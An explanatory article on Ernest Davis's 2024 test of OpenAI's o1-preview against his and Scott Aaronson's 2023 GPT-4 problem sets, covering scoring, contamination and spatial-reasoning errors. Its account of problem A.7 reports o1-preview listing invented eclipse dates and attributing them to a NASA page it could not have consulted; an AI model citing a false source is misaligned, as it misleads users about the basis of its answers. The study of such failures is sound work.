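# Ernest Davis's 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview on math and science problems

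## What did Davis test, and how?

In September 2024 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested o1-preview on 105 math and science problems. OpenAI had released o1-preview that month. It was the company's first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, counted 90 correct answers, far more than an earlier OpenAI system had given, and traced most of the errors to spatial reasoning, which involves working out positions, directions and lines of sight from a description in words.

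Davis tested o1-preview on problems that he and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had used in the summer of 2023 to test GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Davis had written 85 of the problems and Aaronson the other 20. The meaning of the 2024 result depends mostly on how they built that first test.

Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, so he was working for the company whose product he and Davis were testing. Davis has since described himself as "a notorious AI-skeptic" in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems from high school and introductory undergraduate math* (2025). In an August 2023 blog post, *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the study an "adversarial collaboration", meaning a joint project by people who expect different results. By Aaronson's account, they both saw the same performance, but Davis focused mostly on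 its shortcomings.

This was one small test in a long series by Davis. *Reports on Informal Experiments*, the list he keeps on his university page, goes back to 2016, when he collected simple sentences that Google Translate got wrong.

### The three problem sets

Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, divided their problems into three sets with rather different flavors.

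Davis wrote the 32 problems of the Arbitrary Numerical set (A.1 to A.32). The answers are all numbers, except for four that are vectors. The science is mostly high-school or first-semester college material, while the math goes a little further, into three-dimensional geometry, probability and integral calculus. The name "Arbitrary" fits, because each problem combines a fairly random collection of specifics. The authors concede that a human student would find some of the problems tedious, and Aaronson described Davis's taste as "pure pain".

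In Problem A.9, a train has a low whistle tuned to middle C and a high one tuned to the F above it. It blows the low whistle as it approaches a station and switches to the high one as it passes. To the people on the platform, the pitch seems to drop by a whole tone. The task is to find the train's speed.

The solver needs the Doppler effect, which raises the pitch of an approaching source and lowers the pitch of a receding one. From C to F is a rise of five half-tones, yet the listeners hear a fall of two, so the train's motion must account for a drop of seven. A half-tone is a frequency ratio of $2^{1/12}$. If $s$ is the speed of sound and $v$ the speed of the train, a note heard on approach is higher than the same note heard on departure by a factor of $(s+v)/(s-v)$. Hence

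$$\frac{s+v}{s-v} = 2^{7/12}, \qquad v = s\cdot\frac{2^{7/12}-1}{2^{7/12}+1}.$$

If sound travels at 343 meters per second, the train is moving at 68.4 meters per second. Someone who knows that seven half-tones make a musical fifth, a frequency ratio of very nearly 3 to 2, can work out without a calculator that the train is moving at about one fifth of the speed of sound. The problem isn't deep, but the solver has to notice that the switch of whistles and the motion of the train have opposite effects on the pitch. Neither version of GPT-4 solved it.

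Davis also wrote the Calculation-Free set (B.1 to B.53). Each of its 53 questions has a fixed set of possible answers: 36 offer two choices, 10 offer more, and 7 ask for a sorted list. A person who knows the relevant facts, or can look them up on a map, should be able to answer in their head. Davis and Aaronson included several questions of each kind because guessing alone earns a reasonable score.

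| Kind | Problems | Number | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipses | B.1–B.8 | 8 | What an astronaut on the moon sees during an eclipse |
| Distances | B.9–B.15 | 7 | Whether two people can live at stated distances from places and from each other |
| Rivers | B.16–B.20 | 5 | Whether a point on a river can lie an exact distance from a landmark or from another river |
| Clockwise order | B.21–B.32 | 12 | Whether three cities, taken in order, run clockwise on a map |
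| Sorting | B.33–B.39 | 7 | The order of 8 to 11 things by mass, date, duration or distance |
| Satellites | B.40–B.53 | 14 | Which orbits around the earth are possible |

In problem B.52, for example, the question is whether the center of the earth and three satellites can always lie in one plane. If the earth's gravity is the only force, each satellite stays in a fixed plane through the earth's center. The answer is therefore yes, because all three satellites can orbit in the same plane. A person who can picture the orbits needs no further reasoning. Both versions of GPT-4 answered correctly, which Davis called an impressive success in a comment under Aaronson's post.

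Aaronson's Motivated Numerical set (C.1 to C.20) has 20 problems of the kind someone might ask for fun. One is how long you would have, after falling into the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, before you hit the singularity (about a minute). Another, which Aaronson wrote on a flight between New York and Tel Aviv, is how much time an airliner would save on that route if it could fly through a straight tunnel in the earth.

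Some of these are more advanced than anything in Davis's sets. C.14 asks for the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix is invertible when its entries come from the field with two elements, which is arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. A matrix is invertible exactly when no row is a sum of other rows and no row is all zeros. So build it row by row. There are $2^{100}$ possible rows. Once $k$ independent rows are in place, their sums make up $2^k$ of those, and the next row has to avoid them all. The chance of that is $1 - 2^{k-100}$. For the last row it is 1/2, for the row before it 3/4, then 7/8, and so on back to the first row, where failure is almost impossible. Multiplying the chances gives

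$$\prod_{j=1}^{100}\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{j}}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

Davis and Aaronson thought that even strong students would find this challenging. Both versions of GPT-4 solved it.

### How the 2023 test worked

The "versions" were GPT-4 with one of two plug-ins, outside tools that the model could call in the middle of an answer. One was Wolfram Alpha, an answer engine with powerful algorithms for symbolic math and large scientific databases. The other was Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. Davis and Aaronson began testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha on June 28, 2023. They had nearly finished the first two sets when they learned on July 9 that OpenAI had released Code Interpreter three days earlier. They ran everything on Code Interpreter too and finished on August 2.

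They prepared all the questions and answers before testing anything, and neither had used GPT-4 with plug-ins before. This rules out trying problems until some of them fail, which matters because a skeptic helped write the test. They did reword a few ambiguous questions and run those again. They also threw out one problem after running it, when they discovered that it was an open question in coding theory.

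Davis started a new chat for each problem so that one answer could not influence the next, except for the clockwise questions, which he asked one after another in a single session. He gave no worked examples and did not ask the model to reason step by step, though it usually did so anyway.

In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) read all the outputs and graded them by hand, giving partial credit. For instance, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got three quarters of a point when it found the right distance between two stars in meters but could not convert it to astronomical units. They scored a sorting problem by the fraction of pairs in the right order. They published the problems, with their answers and the lightly edited outputs of both systems, on the project's website.

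This is an unusual way to test a language model, since researchers normally run thousands of questions and let a program score the answers. Davis and Aaronson said their problem sets were too small and haphazard for statistics, and they called the absolute scores "meaningless in themselves". They read the answers to diagnose where the systems go wrong.

Reading a model's explanation can mislead, since it may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the answer. The authors worried less about this for the numerical problems, because hardly anyone reaches the right number without a correct calculation. They considered the link between a right answer and correct reasoning much weaker for yes-or-no questions.

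### What they found in 2023

The authors judged that the plug-ins helped, although they ran only a few tests on GPT-4 alone. The worst problems arose in the exchange between GPT-4 and the plug-ins. On one sorting problem, GPT-4 queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and stopped without getting it, although GPT-4 can give that date without a plug-in. On the matrix problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator, and GPT-4 neither estimated its value nor requested a decimal. In another case, GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha the formula for force and got the same formula back.

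The systems did best on problems that a single formula could solve. They were often weak on problems that required several different calculations in sequence, and on those where a person would form a mental picture, as with the eclipses. They sometimes had trouble with very large and very small numbers. But on a problem about radioactive decay, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha accounted for something significant that Davis had overlooked in his own solution.

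Overall, the authors put both systems at the level of a "middling undergraduate student", and Aaronson compared them to an "endlessly enthusiastic B/B+ student". These comparisons are guesses, because no human took the test. The authors also thought the comparison to a student was misleading in one respect, because no real student would solve C.14 and then fail questions about eclipses that a middling high schooler should find easy.

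### What was new in o1-preview

GPT-4 already wrote out intermediate steps in 2023, but OpenAI changed the training for o1-preview. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch post of September 12, describes large-scale reinforcement learning applied to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes on the way to an answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. According to OpenAI, the model learned through this training to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one was not working.

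The second change was in how much computation goes into each answer. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a math exam rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering. Its charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy required repeatedly multiplying the computation.

OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw chain of thought from users, and ChatGPT showed a model-written summary instead. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of misbehavior. This hampers a method like Davis's, which depends on reading the output closely.

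The name needs some care as well. In the system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) published the same day, o1-preview is the "early version" of o1. The boasts that made headlines at launch, such as beating PhD-level experts on science questions, were about the full o1, which the public could not yet use. OpenAI's figures for o1-preview are in an appendix to the launch post:

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
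|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% |

GPT-4o was the company's standard model at the time. The AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school math students in the United States, so the score rose from between one and two right answers to between six and seven. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes them as questions that two experts both answered correctly and that most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access. Guessing would score 25%. o1-preview scored 89.4% on the physics questions but only 59.9% on the chemistry questions. Both figures are below the 96.3% that GPT-6 Astra now scores on the whole test in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

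OpenAI had evidence of a large improvement on contest math and on multiple-choice questions in expert-level science. That improvement might not carry over to Davis's problems, which involved things like train whistles and satellites.

### The 2024 rerun

Davis ran the old problems on o1-preview over a couple of weeks after its release. Aaronson was not a co-author this time, though Davis thanks him for feedback. The pace may have been partly due to OpenAI's limit on messages. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) capped subscribers at 30 messages a week, then raised the cap to 50 on September 17, which would spread a hundred or so questions over about two weeks. The model could not browse the web or use plug-ins. OpenAI had stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024, so Davis could not rerun the older systems and had to compare o1-preview with his records from 2023.

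Davis reported the results in a short note dated October 31, 2024. He marked each answer right or wrong, without the partial credit that he and Aaronson had given before, and then discussed each failure. He had corrected one question, A.17, which used the wrong chemical symbol for phosphorus in 2023. The problems and their solutions had been online for about a year, so o1-preview might have been trained on them. Davis mentioned this possibility but doubted that it affected the results much.

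Davis ran only three of the twelve clockwise questions. The model answered each by taking the cities' latitudes and longitudes and applying a standard formula for the signed area of a polygon, where the sign gives the direction of travel. Davis reasoned that, barring some very strange error, the same method would answer the other nine correctly, so he counted all twelve as correct. He is very probably right, but o1-preview never actually gave nine of the 90 answers counted as correct.

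## How much better did o1-preview do, and how far can the comparison be trusted?

By Davis's count, o1-preview solved 90 of the 105 problems, or 86%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 53 with Wolfram Alpha and about 58 with Code Interpreter.

| Set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
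| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 90 |
| Fully correct answers only | 105 | 47 | 52 | 90 |

The 2023 totals include partial credit, which Davis did not give in 2024. The last row excludes partial credit, which slightly widens the gap.

o1-preview improved most over GPT-4 on the Arbitrary Numerical set, where the score rose from less than a third to three quarters. That set is also the best evidence, because guessing rarely produces the right number. On the Motivated Numerical set, GPT-4 already had about 14 points out of 20, so o1-preview could gain only about six more, and it gained four.

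The Calculation-Free scores need more care, since guessing earns a lot of points there. Davis and Aaronson put the expected score from random guessing at 22.6, but they counted only 13 of the 14 satellite questions. With all 14 it is 23.1. Their item-by-item results from 2023 allow a breakdown by kind of question:

| Kind | Questions | Guessing | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
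|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipses | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distances | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Rivers | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Clockwise order | 12 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 12 (only 3 run) |
| Sorting | 7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 7 |
| Satellites | 14 | 6.6 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 53 | 23.1 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |

About 30 points were available above the guessing level. GPT-4 got 8 of them with Wolfram Alpha and 11 with Code Interpreter, while o1-preview got 25. Measured this way, GPT-4 was much weaker in 2023 than its score of 34 out of 53 suggests, and the improvement is proportionally larger.

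Some of these scores are stronger evidence than others. Someone guessing at random would get all 14 satellite questions right about once in 49,000 tries, so o1-preview's perfect score there is hard to attribute to luck. Its six out of seven on the distance questions is much weaker evidence, because, as Davis points out, a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of doing as well.

### Recounting the 90

The total is slightly generous. Davis describes errors on ten of the Arbitrary Numerical problems but counts only eight as wrong. He does not count A.12 and A.20.

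In A.12, someone cuts the cord of a pendulum in mid-swing, and the task is to find how far the bob lands from where it started. o1-preview treated the bob as moving downward at the moment of the cut, when it was still rising. If that was the only slip, the answer comes out at 2.27 meters instead of 2.36, an error of about 4%. Davis and Aaronson state in *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems* (2024), their annotated record of the earlier test, that an error must be less than 1% to be allowed, so by that standard o1-preview got A.12 wrong.

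A.20 is harder to mark. It asks when one bank account will overtake another, and o1-preview made an off-by-one error. But the official answer is 2053, "more precisely" the last day of 2052, so a lenient marker could reasonably forgive the error. Marking both problems wrong gives 22 out of 32 on the set and 88 out of 105 overall, or 84%.

Davis also credited o1-preview with correct answers to nine clockwise questions without running them. Leaving those out gives a score of 81 out of 96, also 84%. Making both corrections gives 79 out of 96, or 82%.

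The note has a few other slips that don't affect the score but could confuse anyone checking it:

- Davis says that o1-preview missed five Calculation-Free problems and then lists "#s 4-8, and 14", which makes six. His discussion shows that B.4 was right, so the five are B.5 to B.8 and B.14.
- He labels a problem about photons as number 8. It is A.10, and A.8 is about chlorine gas.
- He restates the 2023 result for Code Interpreter on the Motivated Numerical set as 12 right, 3 partly right and 5 wrong. The original table has 11, 5 and 4.

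### Problem by problem

o1-preview lost very few of the problems that GPT-4 had solved. Counting only fully correct answers, it solved 40 problems that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had not, and failed on 2 that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had solved. Compared with GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, it gained 45 and lost the same 2.

o1-preview's misses also overlap heavily with GPT-4's. On 13 of the 15 problems that Davis counted as wrong for o1-preview, neither version of GPT-4 had earned full marks. Both versions had correctly answered the other two, B.8 (an eclipse question) and B.14 (a distance question).

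One of those two losses, B.14, is doubtful because GPT-4 reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The problem asks whether Joe can live 1,000 miles from Walden Pond while Beth lives 1,000 miles from Lake Michigan and 10 miles from Joe. GPT-4 correctly said "Yes", but its explanation, reproduced in Davis and Aaronson's *“Calculation-Free” Science Problems* (2023), checked that a triangle can have sides of 1,000, 1,000 and 10 miles and ignored the distance between the pond and the lake. On B.8, GPT-4's answer and explanation were both correct, so o1-preview did do worse there. A strict marker would also count a loss on A.20, which GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha had solved.

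The pattern is cleanest on the Arbitrary Numerical set. o1-preview solved all ten of the problems that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had solved, plus 14 that it had failed. A sign test gives a rough idea of how unlikely that is by chance. The test ignores the problems on which the two systems did equally well and looks only at the 14 on which they differed. If neither system were really better, each of these would be a coin flip. The chance that all 14 favor the same system is

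$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14} = \frac{1}{8192} \approx 0.0001.$$

Marking A.12 and A.20 wrong leaves 12 differences, all in o1-preview's favor, and raises the probability of such a one-sided result by chance to about 0.0005. So luck is very unlikely to explain the gap on these problems.

The calculation can't support a broader conclusion, because Davis wrote down problems he thought would be interesting to try rather than drawing a sample from some larger population. The problems also aren't independent, since several require the same skill, such as reasoning about a satellite's path over a rotating earth.

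### Was it a fair comparison?

GPT-4 had tools in 2023, but o1-preview had none. It could not browse the web or accept uploaded files, and according to OpenAI, developers could not connect it to their own functions. It also could not run code. Android Authority reported that it could not perform "advanced data analysis", the ChatGPT feature that does this. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024), who read OpenAI's developer documentation on launch day, also listed tool use among the missing features.

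o1-preview therefore had to do all its arithmetic in its own text and recall every physical constant and every city's coordinates from training. That makes its result on the numerical problems more impressive. It also means that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training, because two things changed at once.

Tools did not always help. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored zero on two sorting questions because it stopped after dozens of failed calls. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter scored 0.96 and 0.98 on the same questions without calling its plug-in.

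The 22 eclipse and satellite questions provide the study's closest comparison between the models themselves, because GPT-4 never called a plug-in on them in 2023. Both versions of GPT-4 were therefore working without tools, and each scored 12 out of 22. o1-preview did clearly better, with 18.

Davis had in effect given GPT-4 those 22 questions twice, which also gives an idea of how much results can vary between runs. GPT-4's total was the same both times, but on four questions it was right in one run and wrong in the other. For o1-preview, Davis reports only one result per problem. At 50 messages a week, running all 105 problems five times would have taken more than ten weeks.

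Davis also wrote most of the problems, ran them and marked the answers. Marking leaves little room for bias when a numerical answer is fixed in advance, but A.12 required some judgment. Outsiders can't check the marking as they could in 2023, because his note describes o1-preview's mistakes without reproducing its answers.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Davis judged o1-preview "probably comparable" on these problems to a strong math or physics major with access to Wikipedia and a calculator. As in 2023, no student took the test, so this is his estimate, though it may well be a good one. It also covers only overall performance, and o1-preview still did not match human students on every kind of problem. For example, it still missed half of the eclipse questions.

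### The Dutch exam

Another study of o1-preview that autumn fills several of these gaps. In *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model*, De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024) gave the model an exam that thousands of students had taken, the national Mathematics B final for the highest level of Dutch secondary school. Most students who choose this subject are headed for science and engineering.

The 2023 exam has 19 questions worth 76 points. The researchers sent each question to the model separately, in Dutch. The model could not see images, so they left out the figures and added details in words where necessary. One of them marked the answers with the official key. They tested GPT-4o the same way, and ran the whole exam twice. They also ran the 2024 exam once.

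| Exam | o1-preview, out of 76 | Students at or below that score | GPT-4o, out of 76 | Students at or below that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first run | 76 | 100% | 66 | 96.1% |
| 2023, second run | 74 | 99.7% | 62 | 93.0% |
| 2024 | 71 | 97.8% | 60 | 89.1% |

The average student scored 40.6 on the 2023 exam, and only 24 of 16,414 got everything right. Davis's study lacks a proper human baseline like this one, although this one covers high-school math and not his mixture of physics, geography and geometry.

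Davis's scores show how far OpenAI's best available system had come since the summer of 2023, but they can't show how much of that progress was due to the reasoning training, because OpenAI also improved its ordinary models in the more than a year between his two tests. GPT-4o, which had no special reasoning training, beat about nine in ten of the Dutch students. It might also have done much better on Davis's problems than GPT-4 did in 2023, but he didn't test it. The Dutch results suggest that the reasoning training did add something, since o1-preview lost 7 points over the three runs and GPT-4o lost 40.

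De Winter and colleagues also tested how consistent o1-preview's answers were. They took three questions from the 2023 exam, at least two of which it had answered perfectly on its first attempt, and ran each 20 more times. It got them right 12, 14 and 15 times. They also ran a question it had missed on the 2024 exam about 250 times, and it answered correctly in 89% of those runs. A single attempt could therefore be a poor guide to how often o1-preview would solve a problem.

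If o1-preview's answers were as inconsistent on 20 of Davis's 105 problems as on the three exam questions, with a 70% chance of a right answer on each, luck would typically shift the total by about two points, which is small next to a gap of more than 30. Luck matters much more for individual problems. Any single miss on Davis's list could be bad luck, so the evidence for a weakness is only convincing when o1-preview made the same mistake on several related problems.

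De Winter and colleagues note that the exam is still high-school math, so it can't measure ability beyond that level. They cite a test of o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. That model scored 72 on the 2024 exam, one point more than o1-preview, but only 62.3% on HARDMath, a collection of advanced applied math problems.

A much broader study is less informative. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of OpenAI o1*, tested o1-preview on 27 kinds of task, from chip design to art education, and reported 100% accuracy in high-school math, based on only ten problems. A model that solves three out of four such problems would get all ten right about once in 18 tries. Like Davis, they found that o1-preview occasionally failed on simpler problems while doing well on hard ones.

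### Could o1-preview have seen the answers?

The most serious doubt about Davis's result is data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems or their answers. Davis and Aaronson put both online in August and September 2023, and OpenAI gave October 2023 as o1-preview's knowledge cutoff. The window was short, but the answers could have been in the training data. GPT-4 had no such advantage in 2023, because the problems were new.

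Davis gave no reasons for doubting that contamination mattered much, but his results lend the doubt some support. The correct answers to all 15 problems that o1-preview missed were also online, including the single-letter answers to the four eclipse questions, so the model had not reliably memorized the answer sheet.

Problem A.3 is a better check on whether o1-preview copied published answers. It asks how close to the speed of light a molecule of salt must travel to have the same kinetic energy as a moving piece of zinc. The answer that Davis and Aaronson published in 2023 was wrong by a factor of four, because they had left out a division by two. They noticed the error in September 2024 and corrected it in a version of their file dated September 17, five days after o1-preview came out. Davis counted o1-preview's answer as correct. It seems likely that he marked it against the corrected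 value, though he doesn't say so. If he did, the model can't have copied the published answer.

The Dutch study tested for contamination directly. Students sat the 2024 exam in May, months after the training cutoff, so no model could have trained on it. o1-preview scored 71, against an average of 75 for its two runs on the older exam, and GPT-4o also dropped by four points. De Winter and colleagues attributed the difference to coincidence. A slight benefit from having seen the older exam could also explain it, since both models fell a little relative to the students. But o1-preview still placed in the 97.8th percentile on the new exam, and a model that depended on remembered answers would have done far worse.

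That doesn't show whether contamination affected the results on Davis's problems, which are a different test. A fresh set of similar problems would have shown this, but he didn't have one in 2024. Still, contamination would have to account for many of o1-preview's right answers to change the conclusion. Even if the model had got 20 of its 90 right answers from memory and would otherwise have failed all 20 problems, it would still have been 12 points ahead of the better version of GPT-4.

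## Which problems did o1-preview still get wrong, and why?

Davis concluded that most of o1-preview's errors were either purely geometric or came from a spatial mistake in a physics problem. The count supports him, since 11 of the 15 problems he marked wrong depend on where things are, which way they point or what is in view. These are six from the Arbitrary Numerical set (A.15, A.17 to A.19, A.30 and A.32), four eclipse questions (B.5 to B.8) and one distance question (B.14), though A.17 is borderline. The other four (A.7, A.10, C.16 and C.17) involve little spatial reasoning.

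The causes of o1-preview's errors are less certain than the number of errors, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and some questions asked only for a "Yes" or "No". When Davis writes that o1-preview ignored or failed to realize something, he is inferring it from the answer and any explanation that came with it.

### A satellite and a plane

In A.32, a satellite circles the earth over the poles every 14 hours and 40 minutes. At 1:00 PM it is heading south, directly above 40° N, 10° W. The task is to find when it next crosses the plane of the 40° N latitude circle, and at what longitude.

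A high satellite directly above a point at 40° N is far to the north of that plane, though it's easy to think it lies in the plane. The plane cuts through the earth parallel to the equator, while "directly above" means on the line from the earth's center up through the point. That line moves away from the plane as it rises from the surface.

The period fixes the size of the orbit, which has a radius of about 30,420 km. The earth's radius is about 6,378 km, so the plane lies 6,378 × sin 40°, or 4,100 km, north of the earth's center. At 1:00 PM the satellite is about 19,550 km north of the center. It reaches the plane when its angle $\varphi$ above the equator, measured at the center of the earth, satisfies

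$$30{,}420\,\sin\varphi = 6{,}378\,\sin 40^\circ, \qquad \varphi \approx 7.7^\circ.$$

By then the satellite has traveled 40° − 7.7° = 32.3° of its orbit, which takes 79 minutes, so the time is 2:19 PM. The earth has turned 19.8° to the east in that time, so the point under the satellite has moved west from 10° W to 29.8° W.

According to Davis, o1-preview confused being above a point at 40° N with being in the plane of that latitude. If the two were the same, the satellite would have to pass under the South Pole and come up the other side of the earth, reaching 40° N at about 11:36 PM. Davis doesn't report what time o1-preview gave. The physics probably didn't cause the error, because o1-preview solved A.31, which asks for the height of the same orbit.

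Both versions of GPT-4 had confused the same two ideas in 2023. As a simpler follow-up, Davis and Aaronson asked for the latitude of the point below a satellite that is 10,000 km up and in the plane of the 40° circle. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter answered 40°, but the correct answer is about 14.5°.

### The far side of the moon

The eclipse questions put an astronaut on the near or far side of the moon, during a lunar or solar eclipse, looking toward the earth or the sun. The moon always keeps the same face toward the earth. For someone on the far side, the earth is therefore always below the ground. These are the correct answers:

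| Eclipse | Looking toward | View from the near side | View from the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | Earth | Earth's night side, blocking the sun | The moon's surface in starlight |
| Lunar | Sun | Earth's night side, blocking the sun | The moon's surface in starlight |
| Solar | Earth | Earth's day side, with a small moving shadow | The moon's surface in sunlight |
| Solar | Sun | The moon's surface in earthlight | The sun |

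o1-preview got all four near-side questions right and then gave the same four answers for the far side. In three of them, the astronaut would have to see the earth straight through the moon. In the fourth, the astronaut would see the ground when the sun was in plain view.

Davis says that o1-preview failed to realize that the moon would block the view of the earth. That may not be the whole explanation, because o1-preview correctly answered the question about a near-side astronaut who looks toward the sun during a solar eclipse, and the moon blocks that view too. It seems more likely that changing the astronaut's location had no effect on its answers.

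Four identical failures are hard to attribute to chance, but because they repeat the same mistake, they shouldn't count as four separate signs of weakness.

Correctly describing the far side of the moon doesn't guarantee a right answer either. According to the record Davis and Aaronson published, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha correctly explained in 2023 that the far side always faces away from the earth, but then answered that an astronaut there would see the earth's night side.

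### The other spatial errors

**The cube (A.19).** One corner of a cube, A, is at the origin, and the opposite corner, G, is directly above it on the z axis. The cube can still rotate around the line from A to G. The problem also requires corner B to lie in the x-z plane with a positive x coordinate, which fixes the cube's position and puts corner E at (−0.41, −0.71, 0.58). o1-preview ignored the requirement that B lie in the x-z plane. Without that requirement, E could be anywhere on a circle.

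The pentagon problem (A.18) involves a house-shaped pentagon with a floor 2 units long, walls 1 unit high and a right angle at the peak of the roof. The task is to rotate it until the top of one wall is directly above the bottom of the other, then find the coordinates of the peak. Davis says o1-preview got the geometry entirely wrong.

The official answer of (1.53, 2.34) is also wrong. The roof slopes at 45° and spans 2 units, so the peak is 1 unit above the walls, but the solution code by Davis and Aaronson puts it $\sqrt{2}$ above them. The correct answer is $(3/\sqrt5,\ 4/\sqrt5)$, or about (1.34, 1.79). If o1-preview gave those coordinates, Davis marked a correct answer as wrong. His description of o1-preview's geometry makes that unlikely, but nobody can check without the output.

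**The circle (A.15).** A circle on the earth's surface passes through Cairo, Beijing and Moscow. How much larger is the curved area inside it than the flat disk with the same edge? Take the earth's radius as 1, and let $d$ be the distance from the earth's center to the disk. Then the ratio is

$$\frac{2\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d^2)} = \frac{2}{1+d}.$$

For these cities $d$ is about 0.80, which gives a ratio of 1.108. o1-preview assumed that the circle was a great circle, one that cuts the earth in half, which makes $d$ zero and the ratio 2. Three cities chosen at random almost never lie on a great circle.

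**The polar orbit (A.30).** A satellite passes over both poles and completes an orbit in exactly the time the earth takes to rotate once. It crosses the North Pole moving in the plane of the 0° meridian. At what longitude does it cross the Tropic of Cancer? The satellite travels 66.56° from the pole to the tropic while the earth turns east by the same angle, so the answer is 66.56° W. (It crosses the tropic again on its way back north, at 113.44° W, which the official solution omits.) o1-preview ignored the earth's rotation, despite an explicit instruction in the question not to.

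In problem A.17, two phosphorus nuclei are near each other in empty space, and the task is to find the acceleration of one of them. Both have positive charge, so they repel, but o1-preview had the nucleus accelerating toward the other one. It also got the size of the acceleration somewhat wrong. This is the borderline case because the model may have pointed the vector the wrong way, which is a spatial mistake, or it may have treated like charges as attracting, which is a physics mistake. Both versions of GPT-4 also got the direction wrong.

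In problem B.14, about two homes, o1-preview wrongly answered "No" when asked whether Joe and Beth could live where described. They could, since parts of northern Quebec are about 1,000 miles from both Walden Pond and Lake Michigan. The model gave no explanation, as instructed, so there is no way to tell what went wrong.

### Errors that weren't spatial

The most interesting of these is A.10, where the task is to find the average wavelength of a set of photons. Their energies follow a bell curve centered on 2 electron volts, with a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off so that no energy is negative.

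A photon with energy $e$ has wavelength $hc/e$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $c$ is the speed of light. If $p(e)$ is the probability density, the average is

$$\int_0^\infty p(e)\,\frac{hc}{e}\,de.$$

Almost all the photons have energies very close to 2 electron volts, and they alone would give an average of about 620 nanometers, the wavelength of orange light. But as the energy approaches zero, the wavelength grows without limit, while $p(e)$ approaches a positive number, $p(0)$. Photons with energies between a tiny value $\varepsilon$ and a small value $a$ contribute about

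$$p(0)\,hc\,\ln\frac{a}{\varepsilon},$$

which goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The density $p(0)$ is absurdly small, a decimal point followed by more than 8,000 zeros, but it isn't zero. The average is therefore infinite.

o1-preview calculated the integral without the part that diverges. The question even warns that the answer is not physically plausible, which should have counted against an ordinary finite wavelength. (Davis's own explanation in the 2024 note has a slip here: he writes that the wavelength goes to zero where he means the energy.)

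GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha had come closer in 2023. It got an infinite result, apologized, attributed the result to the integral's behavior at zero energy, and tried to fix this by changing variables. Aaronson, who called this his favorite of Davis's problems, wrote that GPT-4 never allowed for the possibility that a person might ask a physics question with an infinite answer.

This was partly luck, though. Davis and Aaronson think Wolfram Alpha had evaluated the integral as zero. GPT-4's request then divided by that result, which would explain the infinity. Even so, GPT-4 identified where the integral goes wrong, and Davis and Aaronson gave it three quarters of a point.

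Problem A.7 was to count the total lunar eclipses between Jules Verne's death in 1905 and the first moon landing in 1969. The answer is 52. o1-preview got the dates of both events right, then listed eclipse dates that it attributed to a NASA web page. Those dates were unrelated to NASA's, and Davis could not find where they came from. The model could not have consulted the page because it had no web access. In 2023, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had declined to count the eclipses and recommended NASA's catalog instead. That reply also scored zero, but it was more useful than an invented list with a false source.

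The two misses on Aaronson's problems look like ordinary slips. C.16 asks for the entropy of a random positive integer that equals $n$ with probability $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$. Entropy is the average information in an outcome, here in bits:

$$H = \log_2\frac{\pi^2}{6} + \frac{12}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\log_2 n}{n^2} \approx 0.718 + 1.645 \approx 2.36.$$

o1-preview dropped a factor of $\pi^2$ partway through its calculation.

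In problem C.17, IQs follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the task is to find the $n$ for which the number of people with IQ $n$ exceeds the number with IQ $n+1$ by the most. The curve falls most steeply one standard deviation above the mean, at 115. The difference is largest when $n$ and $n+1$ are centered on 115, so $n$ is about 114.5. o1-preview instead found where the number of people rises fastest, at about 84.5.

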